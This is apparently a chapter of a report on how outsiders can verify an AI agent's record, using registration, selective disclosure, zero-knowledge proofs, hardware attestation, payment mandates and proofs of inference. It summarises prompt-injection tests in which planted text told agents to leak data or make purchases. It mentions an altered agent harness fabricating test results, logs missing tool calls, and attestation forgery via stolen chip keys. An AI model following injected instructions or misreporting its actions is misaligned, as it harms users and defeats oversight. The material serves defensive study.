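Announcing a run before anyone knows its result can limit this selection. Medical researchers do this with clinical trials, stating in advance what they will measure and over what period. In terms of the unraveling argument, readers then know that a result should exist and can be suspicious if it doesn't appear.

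Arena's policy for public models is similar. Arena tells users when it adds a public model, can't stop the test once it begins, and publishes the score at the end. A company can test models privately beforehand, but it can't withdraw a public test that goes badly.

The manufacturer could similarly register a statement in January that its agent's record would consist of the agent's payments from one account through the end of June. If in September it showed the supplier only the payments from March and April, the supplier could ask about the other four months. As with a checkpoint, an outside party would have to hold the dated statement.

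Registration limits selection only if the supplier can find every relevant registration. A manufacturer with ten agents could register all ten and mention only the one that did well, or abandon a bad record and start again under a new name. It could also test an agent for months before registering it, though this is less worrying. If the supplier relies only on payments made after registration, private tests can help the manufacturer pick a better agent but can't make those payments look more punctual than they were.

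### Good reasons to withhold

A full record can expose people who never agreed to publicity. Flanagan points out that an agent's dealings may reveal what its user was trying to do, and under what constraints, as well as what the user did. An airline might learn from its website that someone looked at flights. The instructions to an agent might show that this person has a medical condition, has a limited budget, and is travelling to a job interview that their employer doesn't know about, which is more than anyone involved in the booking needs to know.

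Companies have secrets to protect as well. A supplier that saw what the manufacturer pays other sellers could use those prices in its own negotiations. The manufacturer may also have promised to keep its sellers' terms confidential.

These reasons make silence harder to interpret, much as missing records do in Dye's argument. A manufacturer can refuse to show its invoices by citing confidentiality, whether it has made forty late payments or none. If manufacturers could prove their on-time payment rate without revealing anything else, late payers would lose that excuse.

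### Showing one fact and hiding the rest

Some signed credentials let the holder reveal individual entries and keep the others hidden. SD-JWT, an IETF format, does this with salted hashes.

1. The bank adds a different random string, called a salt, to each payment record and hashes the two together.
2. It signs the list of digests and gives the manufacturer the list, the records and the salts.
3. The manufacturer sends the supplier the signed list, along with the records and salts it wants to reveal.
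4. The supplier hashes each revealed record with its salt and looks for the digest in the signed list.

Without the salts, the supplier could guess a hidden record by hashing likely dates and amounts until one matched. The supplier can also count the digests in the list. If there are 240 and the manufacturer opens 200, the supplier can see that 40 remain unopened. However, the format allows the issuer to add decoy digests, which hide the true number of records.

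Two suppliers who receive the same SD-JWT can tell, because the signature and digests match. BBS (Boneh-Boyen-Shacham) signatures avoid this. The bank signs all the records together, and for each supplier the manufacturer derives a new proof that the bank signed the revealed records. The suppliers can't link these proofs unless the revealed records show the connection. This protects privacy, but it also makes it harder for the suppliers to discover that the manufacturer showed each of them a different selection. A BBS proof gets longer with each hidden record, so each supplier can still work out how many records it isn't seeing.

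Both methods reveal or hide whole entries, so the supplier could learn an on-time rate only if it saw the dates of all 240 payments or if the bank calculated the rate and signed it as a separate entry.

A zero-knowledge proof can establish the rate without revealing any of the payments, because it convinces a verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. For example, suppose someone wants to convince a colour-blind friend that two otherwise identical balls have different colours. The friend hides the balls, either swaps them or doesn't, then shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. Someone who can see the colours always knows the answer, while someone who is bluffing has to guess. The chance of guessing correctly twenty times in a row is (1/2)²⁰, or about one in a million. After twenty correct answers, the friend is convinced that the colours differ but still doesn't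 know which ball is which.

Modern versions replace the repeated questions with a single file that a computer can check. The manufacturer's insurer might hold a checkpoint R, the Merkle root of the payment log. The manufacturer could then prove that it knows 240 entries e₁, …, e₂₄₀ for which

- the Merkle root of e₁, …, e₂₄₀ is R, and
- at least 228 of the entries have a payment date on or before the due date.

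The supplier would learn that at least 95% of payments are logged as on time, but wouldn't see any sellers, prices or individual dates. Similar proofs can show that a particular model produced an output, though they take much more computation.

Several proofs together can reveal more than the manufacturer intended. If it proves an exact rate and number of payments for January to May, and then for January to June, the supplier can work out the figures for June.

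The proof also covers only the entries used to compute R. If forty late payments never entered the log, the manufacturer could still prove that the 200 logged payments were all on time. The secrecy makes missing events slightly harder to notice, because the supplier can't check the entries for suspicious gaps in the dates. If the manufacturer had given different roots to several outsiders, it could also choose which root to use in the proof.

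The supplier therefore needs to know who put the set together. If the bank computed R from every payment out of the manufacturer's account and gave the supplier both R and the number of payments, the manufacturer couldn't leave out a late payment. The manufacturer could still keep its prices private, but the supplier would have to get the due dates from the sellers' invoices.

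## Remote attestation and trusted hardware

A bank can vouch for a payment because it keeps its own record, but much of what an agent does leaves no independent record. If the manufacturer says that its agent checks every invoice against the delivery note before paying, the only record of those checks is the log written by the agent's harness. That log may well be accurate, but the supplier can't tell whether the manufacturer altered the harness first, as researchers altered aider to fabricate test results.

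Remote attestation is meant to settle that doubt with signed evidence, rooted in hardware, of which software a distant machine loaded. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, compares an agent's signed log to a logbook that an aircraft's crew writes, and attestation to a flight recorder, which someone other than the airline builds and seals. In the supplier's case, that outside party would be the maker of the server's processor.

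### One attestation from start to finish

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023; RFC 9334) gives the IETF's vocabulary for attestation, which applies to any type of processor. The RFC is informational, not a standard. The attester is the machine under examination, the verifier checks its evidence, and the relying party acts on the result. Here the manufacturer's server is the attester and the supplier is the relying party. The supplier can also be the verifier, or it can use a service it trusts.

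Suppose the manufacturer runs an open-source harness on a server with a suitable chip.

1. As the server starts, it hashes each piece of software before running it. In a common design, the hardware keeps a running value r and updates it for each component c, so that r_new = H(r_old ‖ H(c)). As in a hash chain, the final value depends on every component and on their order. This value is the measurement.
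2. The supplier sends a fresh random number, called a nonce.
3. The chip signs the measurement and the nonce together, using a private key that the server's owner is not supposed to be able to read. The harness can add a short piece of data for the chip to sign as well, such as the digest of its log.
4. The verifier follows a chain of certificates from the signing key back to the chip's maker, which shows that the chip is genuine. It checks that the nonce is the one the supplier sent. It then compares the measurement with a reference value, which is the measurement that the expected software should produce.

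If the harness is open source, the verifier can build it from the published code and compute the reference value. Otherwise, the verifier has to get the value from someone it trusts.

Sokolov tried these checks with a software imitation of a trusted platform module (TPM), a security chip that stores measurements.

| What the verifier received | Result |
|---|---|
| Expected software and a fresh nonce | Accepted |
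| A different digest in place of the model's | Valid signature, but the measurement didn't match |
| An old report in reply to a new nonce | Rejected as out of date |
| A forged account of the agent's action, attached to a genuine report | Rejected |

The test shows that the checks work together, but it used an imitation chip, so it can't show how well real hardware resists attack. The model's digest was also a stand-in, and Sokolov notes that not every deployment measures its model.

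The supplier's nonce in September can show what the server is running then, but the invoice claim is about January to June. *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by separating the party that requests an attestation from the party that checks it later. For example, the manufacturer's insurer could have sent a nonce every week and kept the replies, each covering the latest digest of the log. If the manufacturer had sent its own nonces, the supplier would need an outside timestamp or checkpoint to know when the reports were made.

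### Intel, AMD and NVIDIA hardware

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that isolates a program from the machine's owner and can attest to which program is running. Intel's SGX, an older design, protects a single program. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system), so an existing harness can run inside one with little change. NVIDIA's H100 extends the protection to graphics processors, where language models usually run.

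*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains how AMD's version works. A small separate processor on the chip creates an encryption key for each virtual machine, measures the machine's initial contents and signs the reports. The signing key comes from a secret set in the chip during manufacture. The owner's hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machines, can't read a protected machine's memory or change it unnoticed.

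The hypervisor can still switch the virtual machine off at any time, and SEV-SNP does not guarantee that it will keep running. If the manufacturer saw that a payment had gone wrong, it could stop the harness before any entry reached an outsider. A TEE therefore protects a log's contents better than it ensures that the log is complete.

*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) reports that SEV-SNP's measurement covers only the launch, while TDX has extra registers for software that loads later. The difference matters for an agent that installs new tools as it works.

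If the model runs on a graphics processor, the verifier needs evidence from that chip too. In PAL*M, the protected virtual machine collects a signed statement from the graphics processor, an H100, and includes it in the evidence that Intel's hardware signs. Chantasantitam and colleagues used this to attest how someone had trained, evaluated or queried a language model. The attestation added less than 11% to the running time of common operations.

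### Omega

An attested harness could still have received unreasonable instructions. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) presents Omega, a system that attests to more of what happened when an agent ran on a rented server. For each request, Omega's report covers the agent's code, the model, the input, the rules in force and the result, along with the user's nonce. Omega measures the unchanging parts only once and reuses those measurements, so it hashes only the new parts for each request.

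Omega runs many agents in one protected virtual machine and gives them no direct access to the network. Every message to a tool or another agent goes through a controller, which checks it against the rules, blocks it if necessary and logs the decision. The manufacturer could, for example, allow one call to the payment tool per request or require a person's approval for payments over €5,000. Such rules can stop a wrong payment, but they can't make the agent send one it has missed, so they would provide little support for a claim that the agent pays on time.

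Attesting the platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 seconds and the agent 1.6 seconds, while each input and result added about 0.2 seconds. An operator could store the reports to avoid repeating most of this work. Excluding measurement time, each step of a set of web tasks took on average 7% longer than in an ordinary virtual machine and 36% longer than in a container, a lighter form of isolation. This was still 5% to 20% faster than giving every agent its own protected virtual machine.

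The team also tested five kinds of attack in which planted text told the agent to do something else, such as email out private data or buy a second guitar. Between 90% and 100% of the attempts worked without Omega's rules, and none worked with them, although blocking one kind of attack relied on a person refusing confirmation. The team had written the rules for these attacks, so the result shows that Omega enforces its rules, but not that an operator would think of the right ones. Even when the rules blocked an attack, the agent didn't always carry out its original task correctly. The best of three models made the correct tool call 99% of the time without an attack, 71% under attack without the rules, and 81% under attack with them.

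The prototype doesn't yet include the hardware barrier meant to separate the agents from the controller, and the team also ran its tests without the measured startup. The tests therefore provide little evidence about how the system would handle an agent that attacks the controller. The team estimated that the barrier would slow tasks by at most 0.03%. Bodea and colleagues also used a proof checker to confirm that if a report is accepted, a genuine Omega system computed the result. That proof assumes the hardware's attestation works, and the design doesn't cover physical attacks or side channels, which leak information through things like timing.

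### Proof-of-Guardrail

A manufacturer may not want outsiders to see its agent's instructions, which could contain its negotiating limits. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that lets a developer keep the agent private and attest only that a guardrail ran. A guardrail is a safety program that screens what an agent receives, does or says.

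The developer puts an open-source guardrail inside a wrapper program, and the TEE measures the wrapper before the private agent loads. All the agent's messages go through the wrapper. For an input x and an answer r, the wrapper computes

d = H(x, r)

and the TEE signs d together with the wrapper's measurement, m. The user recomputes both values and checks the signature. If everything matches, the answer came from a run in which that wrapper was in charge.

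The team built this for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Amazon's cloud. Amazon's version of a TEE relies on Amazon's hypervisor, so users have to trust Amazon to measure the wrapper correctly. The verifier caught all 10 attempts to change the guardrail's code, all 100 to change the signed report, and all 100 to change the answer. Running the guardrails and generating answers took 25% to 38% longer than on an ordinary server. Each attestation added about 100 milliseconds, and checking one took 5 milliseconds. The server cost $0.192 an hour, about 18 times as much as a small one that could run the agent unprotected, mainly because the guardrail and its operating system had to fit in protected memory.

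A genuine proof can still come with a harmful answer. One of the guardrails, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of the unsafe messages in the test. Because the guardrail is public, a dishonest developer can look for ways around it in advance. A bug in the wrapper might also let the unmeasured agent bypass it. Jin and colleagues warn against advertising the method as proof of safety.

The wrapper ran inside the TEE, but it also relied on an outside service to run Llama Guard. The attestation could show that the wrapper requested a judgment from the service and how it handled the reply, but the user had to trust that the service had run the right model. The paper leaves each verifier to decide whether to trust such services. A supplier reading "guardrail attested" on a company's website probably wouldn't realise it had to make this decision.

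### AEGIS

AEGIS attests what an agent does while it runs and compares this with its assigned job. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Attestation is All You Need*, designed it for supercomputers that many research groups share. They were worried about agents hijacked by instructions hidden in a data file. Such an agent still has its user's valid credentials and may be running the right code, so neither a login check nor a measurement at startup would reveal the hijacking.

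In AEGIS, each job gets a signed profile that lists which files the agent may open, which addresses it may contact, which tools it may run and how much data it may send. A user can write this profile, start from a template or have a language model draft it from the job description. A program in each machine's operating system then records what the agent does and signs a bundle of evidence every second. A central service compares the bundles with the profile and looks for agents that pass data to one another. Depending on how serious a violation is, AEGIS can slow the job, cut off its access to files, suspend it or end it.

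In tests on one machine, AEGIS detected four kinds of attack in all three trials of each. Detection took about half a second because the attacks were timed to start halfway through the one-second reporting interval. By then, 50 to 519 bytes had typically leaked, which is little data but enough for a password. The central checks used less than 0.055% of the processor's time. In a worst-case test that did nothing but open or read files, recording slowed these operations by 24% and 28% respectively. In simulations of a mixed workload with 500 agents, the total overhead was about 4%.

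AEGIS raised no false alarms, but the team tested it on only six legitimate workflows with 42 actions. In a separate test of four simulated attacks, detection depended heavily on the profile. Rules about file locations alone caught none. AEGIS caught three with its list of known malicious phrases off, which is the default, and all four with the list on. Li and colleagues acknowledge that an action counts as a violation only if the profile forbids it, and that AEGIS reacts only after a violation has begun.

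For a stranger, a more serious limit is that AEGIS doesn't rely on a TEE. It assumes that the operating system, the recording program and the job scheduler can all be trusted. A university that runs a cluster could use it to check a visiting researcher's agent, because the university would be a second writer. But if the manufacturer ran AEGIS on its own servers, the supplier would only have another log signed by the manufacturer.

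### From loaded code to good behavior

To conclude from a valid attestation that the agent behaved well, a supplier has to make several inferences, each of which needs its own support.

| Step | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| The report verifies, so a genuine chip measured this program | Nobody else can use the chip's key |
| The chip measured this program, so the harness works as described | Someone competent has reviewed the code behind the measurement |
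| The harness works as described, so the agent acted properly | The agent's conduct follows from the code |
| The agent acted properly on this machine, so it treated its sellers properly | Everything that affected the sellers went through the attested software |

A measurement identifies code but does not show whether the code is any good. Asad and colleagues point out that a chip will correctly report the measurement of a system with a back door in it. The supplier is unlikely to read the harness's source code, so it would depend on an auditor or on the people who maintain and use the software. Sometimes outsiders cannot review the code. Rezabek and colleagues give the example of a software layer beneath protected virtual machines on Microsoft's Azure cloud, which was closed-source until Microsoft released an open-source version.

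The altered version of aider wrote false records that passed a hash-chain check in all 28 runs. If it had run in a TEE, its measurement would have differed from that of the published version, and the supplier could have rejected its records without reading them. But attestation wouldn't have helped with SWE-agent, whose unmodified code dropped tool calls from its logs, because the measurement would have matched that of the published code.

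The link between code and conduct is much weaker for an agent than for ordinary software. Even a reviewer who has confirmed from the harness's code that it logs every payment instruction can't work out from the language model's weights which invoices the agent will pay. The agent's actions also depend on its inputs, any of which might contain malicious instructions. Otsuka and colleagues observe that a TEE faithfully runs whatever code it receives and can't check whether the agent's intent was legitimate. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) adds that an agent can acquire new tools unnoticed after its attestation.

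Rerunning the model may not establish what it did either, even with the same random seed. Sokolov notes that parallel processors can round numbers differently from one run to the next, so an exact repeat also needs a fixed computing setup.

Attestation is therefore better evidence about the harness than about the agent. If the harness's code is simple, reviewed and attested, the supplier has fairly good grounds to believe that the log accurately records the model's tool calls and their results, and can judge the agent's conduct from it. Attestation would not show that the agent behaved well, but it would give a stranger some reason to believe a log written by the operator.

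An attested log can't establish what happened outside the attested system. The harness receives the bank's reply but can't observe the transfer, so the log could correctly record "payment accepted" for money that never arrived. The manufacturer could also run a second copy of the agent on an ordinary server and send it the invoices it wants to keep out of the log. For a payment, the bank's statement is simpler and more direct evidence than an attestation. Attestation is more useful for conduct that no outsider sees, such as whether the agent compared an invoice with the delivery note.

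### Attacks on the hardware

All of this assumes that the chip's key is secret. Researchers showed in 2025 and 2026 that the assumption can fail on hardware in current use.

- TEE.fail (October 2025) requires physical access to a server, and it let researchers obtain the keys with which Intel machines sign attestations, so unprotected software could pass as protected.
- Battering RAM (2025) also requires physical access, and it exposes secrets in protected memory, so a valid attestation no longer guarantees that a program's data stayed private and unaltered.
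- The attack that Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, made public in May 2026 requires full control of a server's software and firmware but no physical access, and it extracts a root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan chips that allows forged attestations for any firmware version.

The chip makers say they don't claim that their products resist these physical attacks. AMD's notice on TEE.fail, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), says the company plans no mitigations because physical attacks are outside SEV-SNP's scope. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the research doesn't change the company's earlier statement to the same effect. SecurityWeek reports that both companies had taken the same position on Battering RAM. The Hacker News (2025) found no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside research, and reported that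 the researchers recommend software countermeasures, although these are likely to be expensive.

That answer doesn't apply to the Milan attack, because SEV-SNP is supposed to keep out an owner with full control of the server's software. Verifiers normally insist on up-to-date firmware, but a forged report can claim any version, so this check no longer helps. The demonstrated attack affects only the first generation of chips with SEV-SNP, and a cautious supplier could refuse reports from that generation.

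Leaving out physical attacks is defensible for the companies that buy most of this hardware. A hospital that rents a protected virtual machine may worry about a rogue administrator or a hacked hypervisor, but it has little reason to think the cloud company will physically tamper with its own servers. Asad and colleagues describe this as trusting the company as the physical host but not as the operator of the hypervisor.

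The supplier is in a different position if the manufacturer runs its agent on a server in its own office, because the manufacturer wants credit and has physical access to the hardware. Rezabek and colleagues put the cost of such physical attacks at under $1,000. An attack may be too much trouble for thirty days' credit on one small order, but the manufacturer could reuse a stolen key. It could run an altered harness, sign reports that show the measurement of the unaltered one, and present them to every supplier it deals with. The reports would pass each supplier's checks of the signature, nonce and reference value.

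Sakurai (2026) argues in *TEE Anchor* that properly defending against the two physical attacks requires changing how processors encrypt memory, and that waiting for such changes is unrealistic as of 2026.

### Vouching for where the machine is

An ordinary attestation doesn't reveal who has physical control of the server, even though the protection depends on that host being trustworthy. Rezabek, Passerat-Palmbach and colleagues (2025) pointed this out in *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies*, before TEE.fail appeared. They suggested that cloud companies publish the identifiers of their processors, so that a verifier could look up the identifier in an attestation report.

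Proof of Cloud, by Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, adds a second signed report, which comes from a TPM that the cloud company certifies in each of its servers. The verifier must check that this report and the one from the Intel processor come from the same server. Otherwise the manufacturer could run the agent in its office and take the second report from a server it rents in a data centre.

Two things tie the reports together. Their overlapping measurements of the software that started the machine must agree. The Intel report also contains a hash of the key that signs the second report, so a report signed with another server's key won't match. The measurements alone wouldn't be enough, because two servers with identical software produce identical values. The cloud company's certificate identifies the particular machine.

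The strongest version requires customers to rent a whole physical server and install their own hypervisor. The signing key then works only if the hypervisor and the software around it match an approved measurement, so an altered host can't produce a valid report. The team built a prototype of this on Google's cloud. When the cloud company runs the hypervisor itself, the guarantee is weaker and depends more on that company's honesty. In both cases, the formal proof assumes that the company doesn't physically attack its own servers. Rezabek and colleagues argue that the company would lose far more in reputation than it could gain from such an attack. That seems right for a small manufacturer's invoices, but it might be less convincing if the protected data were worth billions.

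Sakurai's TEE Anchor is simpler. Every major TEE gives its processor a unique identifier. An organisation collects the identifiers of the machines it controls and signs a certificate for each. The verifier checks the attestation as usual, then checks that its identifier matches the one in the organisation's certificate. A key stolen from a server in the manufacturer's office wouldn't pass, because the chip maker's certificate ties that key to that server's identifier.

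In Sakurai's tests, the extra check took about 5 milliseconds on Intel's hardware. Proof of Cloud needs reports from a TPM, which take 300 to 550 milliseconds. A supplier that checks one customer's record would hardly notice the difference. It might care more that TEE Anchor works with AMD's chips as well as Intel's, or that Proof of Cloud can also check the host's software.

TEE Anchor lets any organisation issue certificates, including the manufacturer. If the manufacturer certifies that it owns the server and guards it well, the certificate is useful inside the company but gives no assurance to a supplier that suspects the company itself. The supplier needs a certificate from a host with no interest in the manufacturer's credit. So an operator who wants strangers to believe its attestations should probably rent a server from a well-known cloud company, even if it already has a suitable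 server of its own.

Similar schemes differ mainly in who can vouch for a machine. AMD lets cloud companies sign reports with a key that identifies them, while Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements let a machine's owner sign for it. Each works only with its maker's chips. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, which is separate from the system of the same name, keeps a public registry that links processors to locations. Several independent organisations run it, and they add a machine only after a majority vote and checks that can include an in-person visit. This process is slow, but it could suit an operator that wants to keep its own server and have outsiders vouch for it.

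Sakurai has organisations revoke a server's certificate when they sell or retire the server, since its next owner might attack it. A supplier that examines the January-to-June record in September therefore needs to know who held the server from January to June. If the supplier relied on the current list, it would wrongly doubt a sound record when the cloud company had retired the server in August. It would also trust the record for January to April when the company had only acquired the server in May.

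## Provenance of outputs and transactions

Attestation can make a whole log more credible, but sometimes a stranger only needs to check one item, such as a payment, an email or a photograph of a delivery. Provenance is evidence of who or what produced a single item, whereas a history of conduct covers everything an agent did over a period. Good provenance for the payment of invoice 151 wouldn't show a stranger that the agent paid invoice 152 late. But provenance is often easier to get than a history, because the parties to a transaction may sign it for their own protection.

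### One payment, from mandate to receipt

Suppose the manufacturer's purchasing manager wants the agent to buy 100 bearings for at most €2,000 while she is away. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, suits purchases like this. Its current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, uses signed permissions called mandates. A checkout mandate covers the order and goes to the seller, while a payment mandate goes to the companies that handle the money. An open mandate sets limits for a future purchase, and a closed mandate approves a specific one.

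1. The agent drafts the limits, such as the permitted sellers, items and amount. The manager reads and approves them on a "trusted surface", a screen that runs on ordinary code instead of a language model. The screen signs the open mandates, which contain the agent's public key so that no one else can use them.
2. The agent chooses a seller, which signs the terms of the order.
3. The agent signs closed mandates that contain a hash of those terms and a link to the open mandates.
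4. A credential provider, such as a digital wallet that holds the company's card, checks the payment mandates against the limits and releases a payment token.
5. The seller checks the checkout mandates and passes the token to its payment processor, which checks that the manufacturer authorised it for this order.
6. The processor signs a payment receipt and the seller signs a checkout receipt. Each contains the hash of the mandate it answers.

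| Signed item | Signer | Recipients | What the signature supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open mandates | The manager, or the agent's provider | Seller, credential provider, processor | Someone approved these limits for this agent's key |
| Order terms | Seller | Agent | The seller offered these goods at this price |
| Closed mandates | Agent | Seller, credential provider, processor | The holder of the agent's key accepted the terms |
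| Checkout receipt | Seller | Agent | The seller accepted or rejected the order |
| Payment receipt | Processor | Agent, credential provider, sometimes the card network | The processor accepted or rejected the payment |

All of these checks run on fixed code. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* considers it infeasible to prevent prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in what an agent reads), so it treats every agent as a potential attacker.

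The supplier in the running example does not receive any of these items directly. If the manufacturer forwards them, the supplier can check the signatures, but it also needs to know whose keys made the signatures. AP2 allows two arrangements for the manager's approval. An outside issuer can give her a credential and vouch for the screen she uses, or the agent's provider can sign with its own key. If the manufacturer built its own agent and chose the second option, only the manufacturer would be vouching for the approval.

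The payment receipt is more useful to the supplier because the processor signs it. It includes the result, the time and an identifier for the payment, but no due date. The due date might appear in the seller's signed terms, but AP2 leaves the contents of those terms to other protocols. AP2's first version also focuses on cards, with bank transfers planned for later, and card buyers normally pay when they order. The manufacturer could therefore collect hundreds of valid receipts that don't show whether it pays its debts on time.

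Spending limits are also hard for one recipient to check. If a mandate allows repeated purchases up to a total of €10,000, someone has to add up the earlier purchases, but each seller sees only its own sales. AP2 requires the agent's software not to sign overlapping purchases under one open mandate, and it allows credential providers to reject them. A seller with a valid mandate therefore relies on the software and the credential provider to keep the total within the limit.

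These protocols may nonetheless give services a reason to sign, which Figuera found was missing for Sello's receipts. To be paid by an agent through AP2, a seller has to sign the terms and a receipt. Google's *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* announced the transfer of AP2 to the industry group behind passkeys. According to the FIDO Alliance, members from Mastercard and Visa chair the group now developing payment specifications from Google's and Mastercard's contributions. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that EMVCo, which maintains technical standards for payment cards, is working on a way for banks and merchants to see what a consumer authorised.

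### Signed web requests

AP2 limits what an agent can do but leaves sellers to decide which agents to deal with. The IETF draft *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) proposes a way for websites to recognise an agent across visits. The agent signs each request and includes a web address where it publishes its public keys. The website fetches the keys and checks the signature.

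A valid signature proves that someone holding a key published at that address signed the covered parts of the request. The website has to trust the ordinary certificate system to connect it to the right address, and trust whoever controls the address to guard the keys. Meunier and Major note that the signature doesn't show who operates the agent, whether it is benign or whether anyone authorised the request. An agent can also abandon its address and start again at another.

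By default, the signature covers the website's name and the agent's key address, but not the page requested or the body of the message. If the manufacturer's agent sends a seller the message "We accept your price of €1,990", the seller could change the price in its own records and the signature would still verify. Agents can choose to cover a digest of the body, and a stranger who wants to use old requests as evidence should check that they did. The stranger also needs evidence of which keys the address published at the time, because the agent may have replaced them since.

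### Photographs and web pages

C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, is a standard for attaching signed information to images, video and other files. A camera or editing program writes and signs a manifest that contains a hash of the content and can also list the file's creation time, the tool used and any edits. An edited file can carry the manifests of the files that went into it. With these manifests, called Content Credentials, a reader can check the hash, the signature and whether the signer's certificate comes from an issuer on a list the reader trusts.

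If the agent disputes an invoice by sending a photograph of damaged bearings, the credentials might show which camera model took it. The supplier would have to trust that the camera maker protected the signing key and that the certificate issuer checked the maker. Even then, the bearings might be from another delivery. A file without credentials isn't necessarily suspicious, because many programs and websites strip them out.

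For payments, the manufacturer might prefer to show a page from its online bank. A screenshot is easy to fake, and a recording of the encrypted connection can be faked too. TLS, the protocol that protects web connections, encrypts the data with keys that both the bank and the manufacturer hold. Because only the two of them have these keys, the manufacturer can tell that a message came from the bank. But it could also use the keys to fabricate a message that looks as if the bank sent it.

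TLSNotary deals with this by splitting the customer's side of the connection with a second party, often called a notary. Neither holds the complete keys while the bank's response arrives, and the customer must commit to the encrypted response before it could forge a different one. The customer can then reveal only the relevant lines. The notary doesn't see the page's contents, and the bank doesn't have to change anything or know about the arrangement.

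The supplier must trust the notary not to collude with the manufacturer, unless the supplier acts as the notary. Doing so requires a new session with the bank while both parties are online, but the manufacturer can still show old payments because the bank's website lists them.

Other designs require users to trust different things. DECO, which Fan Zhang and colleagues published in 2020, also divides the keys, and adds zero-knowledge proofs so that a customer can prove a fact about a page without showing the page. Town Crier, from 2016, fetches the page inside an Intel TEE, so its users must trust Intel's hardware. Some newer services use a proxy between the customer and the website to record the encrypted traffic. Their users must trust the proxy and assume that the customer can't tamper with its connection to the website.

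The supplier can't make the manufacturer's bank respond to it. These methods partly solve that problem by showing what the bank's website sent on one occasion. But the manufacturer still chooses which account, dates and lines to reveal, and if it owned the website, even a perfect proof would show only that the page came from the manufacturer itself.

### Proving which model wrote a reply

A stranger might also want to know which model produced an output, since an agent's past conduct is less informative if its operator has switched to a cheaper model. Otsuka and colleagues note that a model card, a developer's description of a model, gives no cryptographic guarantee that the deployed model is the one described.

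The strictest check is a proof of inference, a cryptographic proof that a model with particular weights computed a reply from a prompt. The provider first publishes a commitment, a digest that fixes the weights, and each proof refers to it. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents a system that proves an entire reply, including the random choices between words. If the weights are open, anyone can recompute the commitment and confirm that it belongs to the published model.

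Such systems have improved quickly. In 2024, zkLLM could handle models with up to 13 billion parameters. In 2025, *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues) focused on faster proofs for the much smaller GPT-2. Anthropic's FlashProve now handles Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion parameters but uses only 16.15 billion of them for each token (a word or part of one).

| System | Largest model reported | Proving time | Proof size |
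|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | Under 15 minutes per reply | 183 kB for a 7-billion-parameter model |
| Sable, by Solberg | 32 billion parameters | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 134.8 MiB |
| FlashProve, by Anthropic | 400.7 billion parameters | About 111 tokens per second, in batches of 24 | About 18.8 MB |

The times come from different hardware and different lengths of text, so they can't be compared directly. Solberg, who reported the FlashProve figures, has a competing system, but he identifies an important difference in what the two prove. By default, a FlashProve proof checks a single token and doesn't check random sampling, and it doesn't detect when the provider has cut a reply short. However, FlashProve hides the weights, while Sable would leak a closed model's weights after about 20,000 proofs.

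Producing Sable's proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens and costs 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request. If each of the manufacturer's 200 invoices took one such request, proving them all would cost $12.80. The supplier would have to download about 28 gigabytes and spend about an hour checking the proofs on one processor core. That is reasonable for an auditor but excessive for one order of parts.

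The bigger drawback may be that the provider has to run a different version of the model. Because rounding can differ from one run to the next, Sable converts the model to exact whole-number arithmetic. For the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, the converted version's most likely next token matched the original's at only 86.3% of positions. The converted versions of two newer Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics.

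### Spot checks and fingerprints

Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, objects that a proof about a converted model doesn't describe the model providers actually run. Song's system leaves the running model unchanged. The provider commits to the computation's intermediate results and proves only a random sample, allowing for normal rounding differences.

If a fraction σ of the computation is wrong, k random samples all miss it with probability

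(1 − σ)ᵏ

For σ = 0.5 and k = 105, that is 2⁻¹⁰⁵. Song needs a probability this small because a hash of the provider's own commitment determines the samples, so a dishonest provider can keep making new commitments until one produces a favorable set. Even with 2⁶⁴ attempts, its chance of success would be at most about 2⁻⁴¹.

At the default threshold, a provider could skip almost half of the computation or replace almost half of the tokens in every reply and still pass. Reducing the threshold to 10% would make proofs take about 6.6 times as much computation. Song argues that realistic shortcuts, such as sending a request to a cheaper model, affect nearly all of the computation. That seems fair for model substitution, but less so for an agent's payment instruction, where changing a few tokens could change the amount. Song says his system doesn't protect against small changes to the output. The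 system is also at an earlier stage, and a proof for a 0.6-billion-parameter model takes about 450 seconds on a graphics processor.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) also uses sampling. On Llama-2-7B, its proofs were about 3.4 MB and took 12 milliseconds to check, compared with 2.36 seconds for zkLLM. Committing to the whole computation took 5.8 milliseconds, while proving it with zkLLM took 388 seconds.

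Fingerprint checks take even less computation. In SVIP, the provider returns some of the model's processed internal values with each reply, and a separately trained program tests whether they fit the claimed model. *SVIP* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports false negatives below 5%, false positives below 3% and checking times under 0.01 seconds per prompt. Training the program requires access to the model, so, as Song points out, the method is of little help to customers of closed models.

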